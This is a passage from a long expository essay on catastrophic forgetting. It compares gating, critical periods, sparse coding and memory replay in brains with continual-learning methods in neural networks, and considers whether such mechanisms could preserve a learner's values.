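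The effects of acetylcholine and noradrenaline also overlap in the hippocampus. *Separable actions of acetylcholine and noradrenaline on neuronal ensemble formation* finds that both reduce inhibition on a pathway into the CA3 region, but only acetylcholine changes CA3's recurrent network.

### Three-factor learning rules

A neuromodulator reaches many synapses at once, so it cannot by itself determine which of them should change. Three-factor learning rules combine it with the activity of the two cells that a synapse connects:

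change in weight = step size × e × M

The term e is an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that a synapse acquires when activity in the two cells it connects makes it a candidate for change. M is the chemical signal, which may represent reward, surprise or novelty. The synapse changes only if the signal arrives before the mark fades. If the mark halves every second, a reward that comes two seconds late produces a quarter of the full change.

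We can give the two-weight learner a similar gate by multiplying each of its training steps by M. Setting M to 0 during task B freezes the weights, and setting it to 1 restores ordinary training, which damages performance on task A. Setting M to 0.1 gives the same result as 1, but more slowly. A single signal for the whole network can control when learning happens, but it can't steer training to the weights (0, 1) that solve both tasks.

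### Gates in artificial networks

The learner can reach those weights with a more selective gate. Suppose it receives a label for each task, and the gate switches off the first input during A and the second during B. Starting from zero, w2 rises to 1 during A and w1 stays at 0 during B, so the learner solves both. It can also learn the task that maps (1, 1) to 0, which ARTMAP could not add without losing A. The gate switches off the second input under the new label, so w1 gives 0, while w2 still gives 1 under the old label.

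Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, applied this idea to a network that learned 100 tasks. Each task was to read handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different order. For each task, they switched off a random 80 percent of the units in the middle layers. The table gives average accuracy over all 100 tasks. The stabilization method slows changes to weights that matter to earlier tasks.

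| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.1% |
| Gating alone | 61.4% |
| Stabilization alone | 82.3% |
| Stabilization and a task label | 89.6% |
| Stabilization and gating | 95.4% |

Gating alone was not enough because the random groups overlapped. Each task used a fifth of the units in each middle layer, so a given weight between those layers was used in about four of the 100 tasks. Stabilization helps protect these shared weights. After 500 tasks, the combination still averaged 90.7 percent, against 54.9 percent for stabilization alone. But over the 100 tasks, just telling the network which task it was doing produced more than half of the improvement that came from adding gating to stabilization.

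Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues removed the need for a label in *Learning to Continually Learn* (2020). Their system, ANML, has a second network that takes each input and multiplies the main network's internal signals by numbers between 0 and 1. This reduces both how much those signals contribute to the answer and how much the weights behind them change.

To train the gate, they had the main network take 20 learning steps on one handwritten character, then tested it on that character and a random sample of others. They adjusted the gate and the main network's starting weights to reduce the errors, and repeated the process 20,000 times. They then held the gate fixed while the main network learned as many as 600 new characters in sequence, with 15 examples of each. Because they had trained the gate on other handwritten characters, this result doesn't show that it would work on very different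 material.

Later work has largely left open how a network can recognize the context. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reports that a gate set by hand stopped a network from forgetting its first task. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that such methods often assume the network always has access to the context, and that inferring the context has proved difficult. The gates in *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) respond to the network's own activity instead of an outside cue, but that paper is more about retrieving memories than learning a sequence of tasks.

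### What controls the gate

Chemical signals that control when the brain learns protect old learning only if they switch on for the right lessons, and neither novelty nor reward reliably identifies those lessons. For example, a trainee's first weeks in a dishonest sales office are full of new experiences. If novelty raises acetylcholine, it could help the trainee learn how to mislead customers as well as how the products work. A bonus for keeping quiet about product faults would then reinforce the dishonesty.

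Separate contexts can also preserve a value without giving it any influence where it matters. In the two-weight learner, the answers 1 and 0 coexist because each has its own label. A salesman who learned this way might stay candid with friends but silent with customers, and testing his honesty among friends would not reveal the problem.

Anyone who controls the labels can also change the old answer. If they train the learner to map (1, 1) to 0 under task A's label, w2 falls from 1 to 0 and the original answer is lost. A gate that recognized contexts on its own would remove the need to trust the label, but it would have to learn new contexts without forgetting the old ones. Beaulieu and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the gate, but a frozen gate can't correct its mistakes.

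## Critical periods: confining change to an early window

Within seconds or minutes, acetylcholine can make a brain region more or less ready to learn. In some circuits, readiness to learn also changes on a much slower schedule. During a critical period, usually early in life, experience permanently shapes the circuit, but the same experience has little effect later. The brain may therefore protect some early learning from change by closing this window.

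### The eye-closure experiments

In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel raised kittens with one eye sewn shut for their first three months. The kittens were blind in that eye, although nothing in the eye itself explained the blindness (Wiesel, 1981, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*). Most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect.

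*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that after at least a month with one eye closed, over 98 percent of the recorded cells did not respond to that eye. Disuse alone could not explain this loss, because when Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both. They concluded that the two eyes compete for the same cells, and that the open eye had taken over the closed eye's cells.

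*Treatment of amblyopia in the adult* reports that kittens' sensitivity to eye closure begins suddenly around the fourth week of life, is strong from the sixth to the eighth, and is gone after the third month. Wiesel found that monkeys are most sensitive in their first six weeks, when a few days of closure are enough to have an effect, and lose the sensitivity by the age of two. In people the window may last five to ten years. Children born with cataracts often have permanently poor sight even after surgery, whereas adults who develop cataracts see normally after the same surgery.

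The end of the window prevents repair as well as damage. In some monkeys that had one eye closed, Hubel and Wiesel opened that eye and closed the other. If the monkeys were three weeks old at the switch, nearly all the recorded cells came to respond to the newly opened eye, but if they were a year old, the cells had still not shifted to that eye two and a half years later.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, suggest why a brain would run this risk. Later stages of vision build on the features that the first stage detects, such as the orientation of an edge. If the first stage kept changing, the later stages could no longer rely on its output.

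### What opens and closes the window

The standard account of the mechanism, which owes much to the Harvard neurobiologist Takao Hensch, begins with fast-firing inhibitory cells that contain the protein parvalbumin. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* describes experiments by Fagiolini and Hensch in which extra inhibition opened the window early. Deleting an enzyme that helps make GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, kept the window from opening. Mueller-Buehl, Wegrzyn and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome*, add that a drug boosting GABA's effects restored plasticity in mice without the enzyme.

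Gorzek and Trachtenberg doubt that the window opens in this way. They argue that vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, but that the usual measurement, the balance between the eyes, doesn't detect it. In each hemisphere, the eye on the opposite side dominates at first. Closing that eye in the first week impairs the cortex's developing responses to the open eye, so the balance barely shifts. In their view, inhibition consolidates changes that vision has already made. They do accept that the window closes, which is what matters for the dilemma.

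As the window closes, several molecular "brakes" on plasticity appear. Perineuronal nets, meshes of sugars and proteins, form around the parvalbumin cells, where they stabilize existing synapses and hinder new ones. Levels of a protein called Lynx1 also rise. According to *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity*, Lynx1 binds to nicotinic receptors and limits their activation, so the adult visual cortex responds less to acetylcholine even though plenty still reaches it. The insulation around nerve fibers is another brake. Starkey, Horstick and Ackerman (2023) report in *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* that adult mice without the receptor for one of the insulation's proteins still shift their eye preference after one eye is closed.

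### Reopening the window in animals

In 2002, Pizzorusso, Medini and Berardi tested whether perineuronal nets prevent this plasticity in adults. They found that the nets form as the critical period ends, and that raising rats in the dark delays their formation. They then treated the visual cortex of adult rats with chondroitinase-ABC, an enzyme that breaks down a main component of the nets, and closed one eye. The cortex's responses shifted toward the open eye, as they would in a young animal.

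Other brakes on plasticity can also be released. Mice that lacked Lynx1 and had spent their critical period with one eye closed recovered normal sight as adults when experimenters reopened the eye. *Lynx1 suppression reopens the window for effective rehabilitation after stroke in mice* (Nakanishi, Itokazu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to recovering movement after a stroke. *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults* shows that a change in surroundings can be enough, without an added enzyme. The adult brain evidently keeps the ability to make these changes but suppresses it.

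Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, studied an early window for social learning. Young mice readily learn to prefer bedding that they associate with other mice, but adults do not. The researchers gave 96-day-old male mice a single injection of either a drug or salt water and tested them two days later. In the psilocybin experiment, the 17 mice given salt water showed no preference for the social bedding, while the 15 given psilocybin preferred it. LSD, ketamine and ibogaine had the same effect, as MDMA had in an earlier study. Drugs whose felt effects last longer in people generally kept the window open longer.

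| Drug | Felt effects in people | Window in adult mice |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 30–120 minutes | At least 2 days, closed by 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 3–6 hours | At least 2 weeks, closed by 3 |
| MDMA | 3–6 hours | At least 2 weeks, closed by 4 |
| LSD | 8–10 hours | At least 3 weeks, closed by 4 |
| Ibogaine | 36–72 hours | At least 4 weeks |

The drugs had no effect on how strongly mice learned to associate a place with cocaine, so they did not make all learning easier. In brain slices, the hormone oxytocin again weakened certain synapses in a reward area, as it does in young mice, but ordinary transmission there was unchanged. Nardou and colleagues call this metaplasticity, a change in how readily synapses can change. These results suggest that a drug can reopen one critical period while leaving others closed.

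### Evidence in people

The best-known attempt to reopen a critical period in people is a small study of 24 young men with little or no musical training, reported in *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch* (Gervain, Vines and colleagues, 2013). Absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing a reference note, rarely develops in people who start music after age nine. Valproate, a drug for epilepsy and mood disorders, blocks an enzyme that acts as another brake on plasticity.

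The men took valproate or a placebo for 15 days. In the second week, they watched daily ten-minute videos that paired six notes with six first names. They were then asked to name 18 piano tones. The valproate group averaged 5.09 correct answers and the placebo group 3.50 (p = 0.02 for the difference between the groups). Guessing would average 3. After a break, 18 of the men switched treatments and learned six new notes. This time the valproate group averaged 2.75 and the placebo group 3.33, neither better than chance.

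Gervain and colleagues suggest that the first set of names interfered with the second. That may be right, but the positive result then comes from only 23 men, after a software fault lost one man's data. There was no test before treatment, so the valproate group may have started out better. Of the 18 men who took both treatments, 17 correctly guessed which was which, mostly from side effects. The valproate group's average score of 5.09 out of 18 is 28 percent, far below the 70 to 99 percent typical of people with absolute pitch.

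The window for learning absolute pitch may be less firmly closed than was assumed in the valproate experiment. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* points out that the case for a critical period rests largely on failures to teach adults, and reports that some adults learned after intensive training. *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood* (Wong, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) also reports success. If adults can learn absolute pitch through practice alone, better learning on valproate does not necessarily mean that the drug reopened a critical period.

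The only human data in Nardou and colleagues' psychedelics study were the durations of the drugs' effects. *Learning as the unifying mechanism of psychedelic action* (Caulfield, Young and Mehta, 2025) says that reopening is well established in animals but hard to measure in people except through behavior. The cataract cases show that human critical periods close, but nobody has yet clearly shown that a drug can reopen one.

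### Critical periods and learning rates in artificial networks

Artificial networks can have critical periods that nobody designed. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained image classifiers first on blurred pictures, as if seen through a cataract, and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never reached normal accuracy, however much they then trained on sharp pictures. Early training on upside-down pictures did no lasting harm. The effect of blur also appeared when the training steps stayed the same size, so it did not depend on the usual practice of shrinking them over time.

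That practice, called learning-rate decay, is a deliberate way to close a window. In one experiment in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used a typical schedule, with a step size of 0.1 for the first 60 passes through the data, 0.02 for the next 60, 0.004 for the next 40 and 0.0008 for the last 40. Large early steps let the network find a rough solution, and small later ones let it settle.

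If the two-weight learner finishes task A at (0.5, 0.5) and starts task B with a step size of 0.0008, w1 falls only to 0.46 after 100 steps. The answer on A is still 0.96, but the answer on B is 0.46, when it should be 0. After 10,000 steps, the learner has learned B and done nearly all the usual damage to A. Protecting A permanently requires a step size that shrinks fast enough. If it starts at 0.1 and halves after every step, w1 never falls below about 0.41. The answer on A then stays above 0.9 however long training lasts, but the learner never masters B.

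A falling learning rate is also easy to undo. Dohare and colleagues reset the rate to 0.1 whenever they gave the network new image classes to learn.

### Loss of plasticity

Raising the learning rate does not always restore the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues built a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. In each task, a network made 250 passes through 1,200 pictures to learn to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline had to come from the network. Early on, the networks classified up to 88 percent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network or worse at every learning rate tested.

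In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. The floor and the task stayed the same throughout. A learner's changing behavior changes the experience it learns from, so it can lose plasticity even in a stable environment.

Dohare and colleagues found several changes inside the failing networks. Many units had become inactive. In a common type of network, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights do not affect the error, so gradient descent stops adjusting them and the unit stays inactive. Other units had become too similar to one another to add much variety. The weights had also grown, so a step of a given size changed them proportionally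 less.

Pulling all weights slightly toward zero at each step helped in many cases, but it left the robot's weights too small for it to settle on a good way of walking. Some popular training methods, including the optimizer Adam, made the loss of plasticity worse.

### Continual backpropagation

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues favor, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with fresh ones. After each ordinary training step, it updates a running score for every unit in the middle layers:

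new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights)

A unit with an old utility of 0.2, an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 gets a new utility of 0.198 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.201. The algorithm then gives the unit with the lowest utility in a layer new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't affect the network's output until it has learned something. New units are exempt from replacement for a set number of steps because they would otherwise have the lowest utility immediately.

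Continual backpropagation rarely replaces units. In a test with 100 classes of pictures, it replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 steps. The networks learned five classes at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. By the end, an ordinary network was 5 percent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes. Continual backpropagation eliminated this gap.

In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the paper, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He finds it odd that the field needs the term "continual learning", because learning has no special phase after which it stops. Since the world is far more complex than any learner, a learner's approximations will always need updating. Sutton and Javed therefore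 want to build a mind that keeps learning and stays coherent.

The 2024 experiments give this view only partial support. They show that a network can keep its ability to learn, but they did not test whether it retains what it learned earlier. In the ImageNet series, the researchers scored only the current task and reset the output layer before each new one. In the test with 100 classes, the old pictures stayed in the training data as new classes were added.

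### Whether larger language models avoid it

A larger network has more units to spare, so scale might solve the problem without a new algorithm. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* tested this on eight language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the weights that encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

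At first, learning other languages often made Vietnamese easier, especially for the larger models. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The turning point came later in larger models, roughly according to this formula:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the number of weights delays the decline by about 77 percent. The formula predicts that the decline will begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both figures are extrapolations, and today's leading models are much larger. The declines were small, so they don't mean that large models are about to stop learning.

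Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. No single internal change explained the results. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer went nearly silent, but the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity without a continuing rise in silent units.

### Could values close early while skills stay open?

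A learner might acquire its values during an early critical period, then keep learning skills after the values are fixed. Different brain functions develop on different timetables. *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* lists critical periods for the senses, vocal behavior, cognitive functions and emotional traits, and suggests that abilities such as language may depend on simpler ones developing in the right order.

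Gorzek and Trachtenberg think that the whole cortex learns from the start and that only certain connections lose their plasticity, mainly those that bring signals into the sensory areas. They reject the idea that critical periods pass from one area of the cortex to the next. Their view fits Wiesel's finding that when a monkey's eye was closed at about one year of age, the incoming fibers no longer rearranged, but cells further along still shifted toward the open eye. On either account, stable and plastic connections can coexist, which Gorzek and Trachtenberg say may solve the dilemma.

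The brain connections known to become hard to change after a critical period carry simple features, and no comparable period is known for honesty or care for others. The closest evidence comes from mice, and it concerns social rank and a taste for company, not values. *An Adolescent Sensitive Period for Social Dominance Hierarchy Plasticity* finds that losing contests can change a mouse's social rank during adolescence, and that deleting Lynx1 extends this into adulthood.

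Even closing the right connections might not preserve behavior. Suppose the two-weight learner can change only w2 during task A, so it ends at (0, 1). We then close w2 and open w1. Task B does no harm because the learner already solves it. But a later task that maps (1, 0) to 1 raises w1 to 1, which changes the answer on A from 1 to 2 even though w2 has not moved. Similarly, a salesman could keep a childhood aversion to lying but learn at work that leaving out a fault does not count as a lie.

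Closing the window also preserves any flaws already present, such as the poor vision of a child whose cataracts were treated too late. Reopening it could allow those flaws to be corrected, but *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* describes renewed plasticity in adults as a time of vulnerability as well as opportunity. What the learner acquires during that time depends on who is teaching it.

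Keeping a network able to learn new skills can also put its values at risk. Continual backpropagation bases a unit's utility mostly on the last few hundred steps. A unit that supports honesty but is active only when lying would be advantageous could go unused for long stretches of ordinary work. After 1,000 steps of inactivity, its utility would be less than a ten-thousandth of what it had been, and the algorithm might replace it to make room for a new skill.

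## Sparse coding and pattern separation: giving old and new different cells

A critical period protects early learning by stopping later change. A learner could instead stay plastic for life if it stored new learning in separate cells, where it could not damage what was already learned. The neuroscientist David Marr developed a version of this idea for the cerebellum in 1969, and the psychologist Robert French applied it to catastrophic forgetting in 1991. Both relied on sparse codes, in which only a few cells respond to any one input, so two inputs seldom use the same cells.

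### How overlap causes interference

The two-weight learner shows how much damage overlap does. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so all the changes during task B add up to B's input multiplied by a single number, the correction. The effect on task A is:

change in the answer on A = correction × (a1 × b1 + a2 × b2)

Here a1 and a2 are A's inputs, b1 and b2 are B's, and the sum in brackets is their overlap. Training on B lowered w1 from 0.5 to 0, a correction of −0.5. The overlap of (1, 1) and (1, 0) is 1, so the answer on A fell by 0.5. When B's input was (1, −1), the overlap was 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer on A did not change.

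Now suppose the learner has 1,000 cells, each with its own weight, and every input switches on k of them at random. Each of A's k cells has a k in 1,000 chance of also responding to B, so the expected overlap is k²/1,000. With 500 active cells, two inputs share 250 on average. With 20 active cells, they share 0.4 on average, and about two thirds of pairs share none. To raise the answer on B by 1, training has to raise each active weight by 1/k. This changes the answer on A by an average of 0.5 with the dense code and 0.02 with the sparse one.

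There are about 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 cells from 1,000, so the learner won't run out of codes, but it can run out of cells that earlier lessons haven't used. Each cell responds to one input in 50, so after 500 lessons it has taken part in about ten.

### Marr's pattern separator

In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, Marr (1969) tried to explain how the cerebellum learns motor skills. He proposed that each Purkinje cell, which carries the cerebellum's output, learns to recognize the many contexts in which a particular small movement is needed. Signals about the context arrive on mossy fibers and pass through a much larger population of tiny granule cells, a stage Marr called a "pattern separator", before reaching the Purkinje cells.

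A granule cell receives input from only four or five mossy fibers. Suppose it fires only when R particular fibers are active together. If two contexts share a fraction s of their active fibers, they share only about s^R of their active granule cells. With R = 4, contexts that share half their active fibers share about 6 percent of their active granule cells. The separation is weaker for nearly identical contexts, since those that share 90 percent of their active fibers still share about 66 percent of their active granule cells.

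Marr estimated that this recoding uses 200,000 granule cells to connect about 7,000 mossy fibers to each Purkinje cell. Inhibitory cells keep most of the granule cells inactive. *Memory, modelling and Marr* (Willshaw, Dayan and Morris, 2015) reports that the recoding reduced the share of active cells from between 1 and 25 percent to 0.25 percent. Marr's calculations assumed random wiring, which he thought was probably false, though he expected real wiring to do at least as well.

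### Evidence from the hippocampus and the fly

Marr's later theory of the hippocampus, which many researchers regard as a fast store for recent events, did not use pattern separation. Willshaw and colleagues point out that about the same share of cells was active in every layer of that model. Other researchers later proposed that the dentate gyrus performs pattern separation. This part of the hippocampus has its own granule cells, which receive signals from the entorhinal cortex and pass them to CA3.

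Jill Leutgeb, Stefan Leutgeb and colleagues recorded from the dentate gyrus and CA3 while rats explored a box that the experimenters gradually reshaped from a square to a circle. Small changes in the box produced large changes in how dentate cells fired. The review *Extra-hippocampal contributions to pattern separation* describes several such experiments, in which the dentate gyrus amplified small differences in its input. The results only partly fit the idea of different cells for different things, because the dentate gyrus changed its pattern of firing, whereas CA3 recruited separate groups of cells.

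Damage to the dentate gyrus impairs pattern separation, as the theory predicts. Rats with dentate lesions had trouble remembering which of two places an object had been in, especially when the places were close together. *Dentate Gyrus NMDA Receptors Mediate Rapid Pattern Separation in the Hippocampal Network* (2007) reports on mice that lacked a receptor needed for plasticity in the dentate gyrus's granule cells. The mice learned to fear a place as well as normal mice did, but were worse at telling it from a similar one. According to *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus*, the path from the dentate gyrus to CA3 seems necessary for storing spatial memories but not for recalling them. That makes sense if separation matters mainly when the brain has to store a new memory in unused cells.

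These experiments tested whether animals could tell similar places apart, which is not quite the same as testing whether a new memory damages an old one. Models of the circuit also provide only indirect evidence. In *Selective inhibition in CA3*, Kim and Kim (2025) simulated a dentate gyrus with strong inhibition and found that it almost completely separated more than 85 percent of input pairs without any learning. However, they set its connections by hand while checking how well it separated patterns, so the simulation shows that such a circuit can separate patterns, but not that the brain's circuit is wired this way.

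The evidence in people is weaker still. Bakker, Kirwan and colleagues (2008), in *Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampal CA3 and Dentate Gyrus*, scanned people as they looked at pictures of objects, some of which closely resembled earlier ones. The combined region of CA3 and the dentate gyrus responded to the lookalikes much as it did to new objects. But the scans could not distinguish the two areas or show which cells were active. A later study, *The impact of ageing reveals distinct roles for human dentate gyrus*, noted at the outset that nobody had yet confirmed the two areas' separate roles in humans.

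Fruit flies have a similar circuit for smell, called the mushroom body. About 50 types of input neuron send signals to some 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, and each Kenyon cell samples only a handful of inputs. A single large inhibitory neuron then silences most of the Kenyon cells, leaving perhaps one in ten or fewer active for any odor. In 2014, Gero Miesenböck's group at Oxford blocked this inhibition. More Kenyon cells responded to each odor, and the codes for different odors overlapped more. The flies could still learn to tell very different odors apart, but not similar ones. This is cleaner evidence than the dentate lesions provide, because the experimenters made the code less sparse without removing any cells.

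### French's sharpened networks

Ordinary backpropagation does nothing to keep codes apart. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed catastrophic forgetting on overlap between patterns of activity in the middle layer. French's remedy was "activation sharpening". At each step, the network slightly raises the activity of its k most active middle units and lowers that of the rest:

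- for the k most active units, new activity = old activity + 0.2 × (1 − old activity)
- for the others, new activity = 0.8 × old activity

An activity of 0.9 becomes 0.92, while 0.2 becomes 0.16. The network then adjusts its incoming weights to make the sharper pattern permanent.

French trained a network with eight middle units on 11 associations, then on a new one, and measured how long it took to relearn one of the originals. An ordinary network took 330 training cycles on average. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81 and sharpening two reduced it to 53, but with three it rose to 175, and with four the benefit was gone. French suggested sharpening just enough units to give every input its own combination. Eight units offer only eight codes with one active unit but 28 with two, which fits the finding that sharpening two worked best. Sharpening made the old association faster to relearn,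 but the network still nearly always failed when it first saw that association again.

Three years later, French found that sharpening could make forgetting worse. In *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* (1994), networks with ten middle units learned to identify the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes. They then learned ten invented members who belonged to one party but voted with the other on six key issues. Sharpened networks took longer than ordinary ones to relearn the original 50. Sharpening had concentrated both parties' codes on the same few units, so changes to those units disrupted both codes, and few other active units could compensate.

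The k²/1,000 formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes each input activates cells independently of the others. If every input activated 20 cells from the same 40, any two would share ten on average, even though 98 percent of the cells were silent each time. French's new method pushed each middle-layer pattern away from the previous one, and pushed it further when their correct answers differed more. It used many units instead of a few and cut relearning time by more than half.

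### Updating a small part of a language model

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to language models. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers. For each word or part of a word, the layer runs four parallel searches, each finding the 32 slots whose keys best match the current signal. It then combines the values from those slots.

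Reading few slots was not enough to prevent forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore trained only slots that the new material used unusually heavily. They scored each slot by a formula borrowed from document search:

score = (slot's share of all reads in this batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

A batch is a small group of training examples. N is the number of comparison batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those in which the model read the slot. Suppose a slot receives 1 percent of the reads. If the model also read it in all 1,000 comparison batches, the logarithm is zero and so is the score. If the model read it in only nine, the score is 0.01 × 4.6 = 0.046. Training changes the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main test, and leaves everything else frozen.

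Lin and colleagues had models learn 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested them on other general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and by 71 percent after LoRA, which trains small additions to frozen weights. They fell by only 11 percent after sparse memory fine-tuning, and the models learned the new facts at least as well. The methods used different optimizers, but sparse memory fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all of them used the same one. Choosing memory slots only by how often the new facts used them caused more forgetting, so it mattered which slots changed as well as how many.

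Later tests on a smaller model, with 500 million weights, have been less favorable. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an already trained model. Sparse updates again caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but the best rule for choosing slots depended on which questions the model was learning. The same four researchers then trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions, and the table gives the results from their paper, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

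| Method | Medical exam | Trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Sparse memory fine-tuning forgot almost nothing, but it learned less than half as much as full fine-tuning, so some of its stability may come from having learned less. To control for this, Lin and colleagues tried many settings of each method and found that theirs forgot less for the same amount of learning. Nobody has yet done this for the medical questions, which may also require broader changes than isolated facts do.

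Separate storage can also move the interference to recall. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes a model that picks one stored fact for each question. As the store grows, the model has more facts to choose from and becomes more likely to pick the wrong one.

### The price of separation

French argued in 1991 that a network that forgets less by separating its codes will also generalize less. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky disagreed, because sharpened networks kept about the same overall level of output activity. French replied that the level stayed the same but the outputs lost detail, so the network could no longer distinguish some inputs. French's later review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, also lists poorer generalization as a drawback of sparse coding.

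The two-weight learner supports French's argument. The overlap between its tasks lets learning A help with B, but it also lets learning B damage A. Learning A moved the learner's answer on B's input, (1, 0), from 0 to 0.5. That made the answer wrong, since B's correct answer is 0, but if the correct answer had been 1, learning A would have moved it halfway there.

We can remove the overlap by giving the learner one cell that fires only when both inputs are on and another that fires only when just the first is on. Learning task B then leaves A's answer at 1, but the learner no longer learns anything about B from A. As with ARTMAP, separation can't help with the task that maps (1, 1) to 0.

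Overlap does no harm when new items fit what the network already knows. The review describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who first trained networks on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Training on new items from that domain then no longer caused catastrophic interference, because they resembled the old ones. A learner with good general knowledge can therefore tolerate more overlap than one that starts from nothing.

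### Values need some overlap

Poorer generalization matters for values because a child who learns not to cheat at cards should later be less inclined to cheat on taxes. If each situation activated a random 20 of 1,000 cells, the lesson would affect honesty on taxes only 2 percent as much as honesty at cards. With 500 active cells, it would affect honesty on taxes half as much, but a job that taught the same person to pad expense claims would also do 25 times as much damage to their honesty at cards as it would with 20 active cells.

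Real codes are not random, and a better code would group situations by what matters morally, such as whether someone is relying on your word. Honesty learned in one of those situations could then spread to the others, and learning to type would not affect it. But the lessons most likely to damage a value involve the situations in which it should apply. If a salesman's training is all about customers who rely on his word, this code would not protect his honesty.

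Sparse memory fine-tuning suggests a partial way around this, because a model can use a slot without training it. If a value depends on slots that the model reads in many kinds of text, those slots get low scores, so they stay fixed but still influence new tasks. But like continual backpropagation, the method puts at risk anything that supports honesty only in rare situations. If two slots get the same share of reads in a new lesson, a slot that the model read in one of the 1,000 comparison batches scores about nine times as high as one that it read in 500, so training is more likely to overwrite the rarely used slot.

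Engineers could add examples of these rare situations to the comparison text. Lin and colleagues found that the model forgot more when they used the trivia questions themselves as the comparison text, so the choice of text matters. But they tested knowledge and reasoning, not values. Freezing the slots also wouldn't guarantee honest behavior, because newly trained slots contribute to the same answers.

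## Two memory systems, replay and sleep

Sparse codes separate new learning from old, but they also limit how much one lesson can help with another. A brain might avoid this limitation with two memory systems, one that stores experiences separately and another that learns what they have in common. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argue that mammals have both. In their theory, the hippocampus quickly records an experience in a sparse code and later reactivates it many times. Each reactivation slightly changes synapses in the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer. Other experiences come up between these reactivations, so the neocortex learns the new experience alongside old ones.

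### Evidence from amnesia

The theory draws heavily on studies of amnesia. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from a patient known as HM, he could hardly form new memories of events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation but kept older ones.

Animals show a similar pattern. In 1992, Kim and Fanselow gave rats 15 shocks, each paired with a tone, and damaged each rat's hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats that had the surgery after one day showed hardly any fear when they returned to the place of the shocks. The longer the delay before surgery, the more fear the rats showed. Two memory stores that only faded, even at different speeds, could not explain this, because an older memory would never be stronger than a newer one. Memory outside the hippocampus must have strengthened after the shocks.

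Researchers disagree about how complete the transfer is. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* (2021) describes a rival account, multiple trace theory, in which the hippocampus stores a memory again each time it comes to mind. On that view, some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life.

### Learning about the penguin

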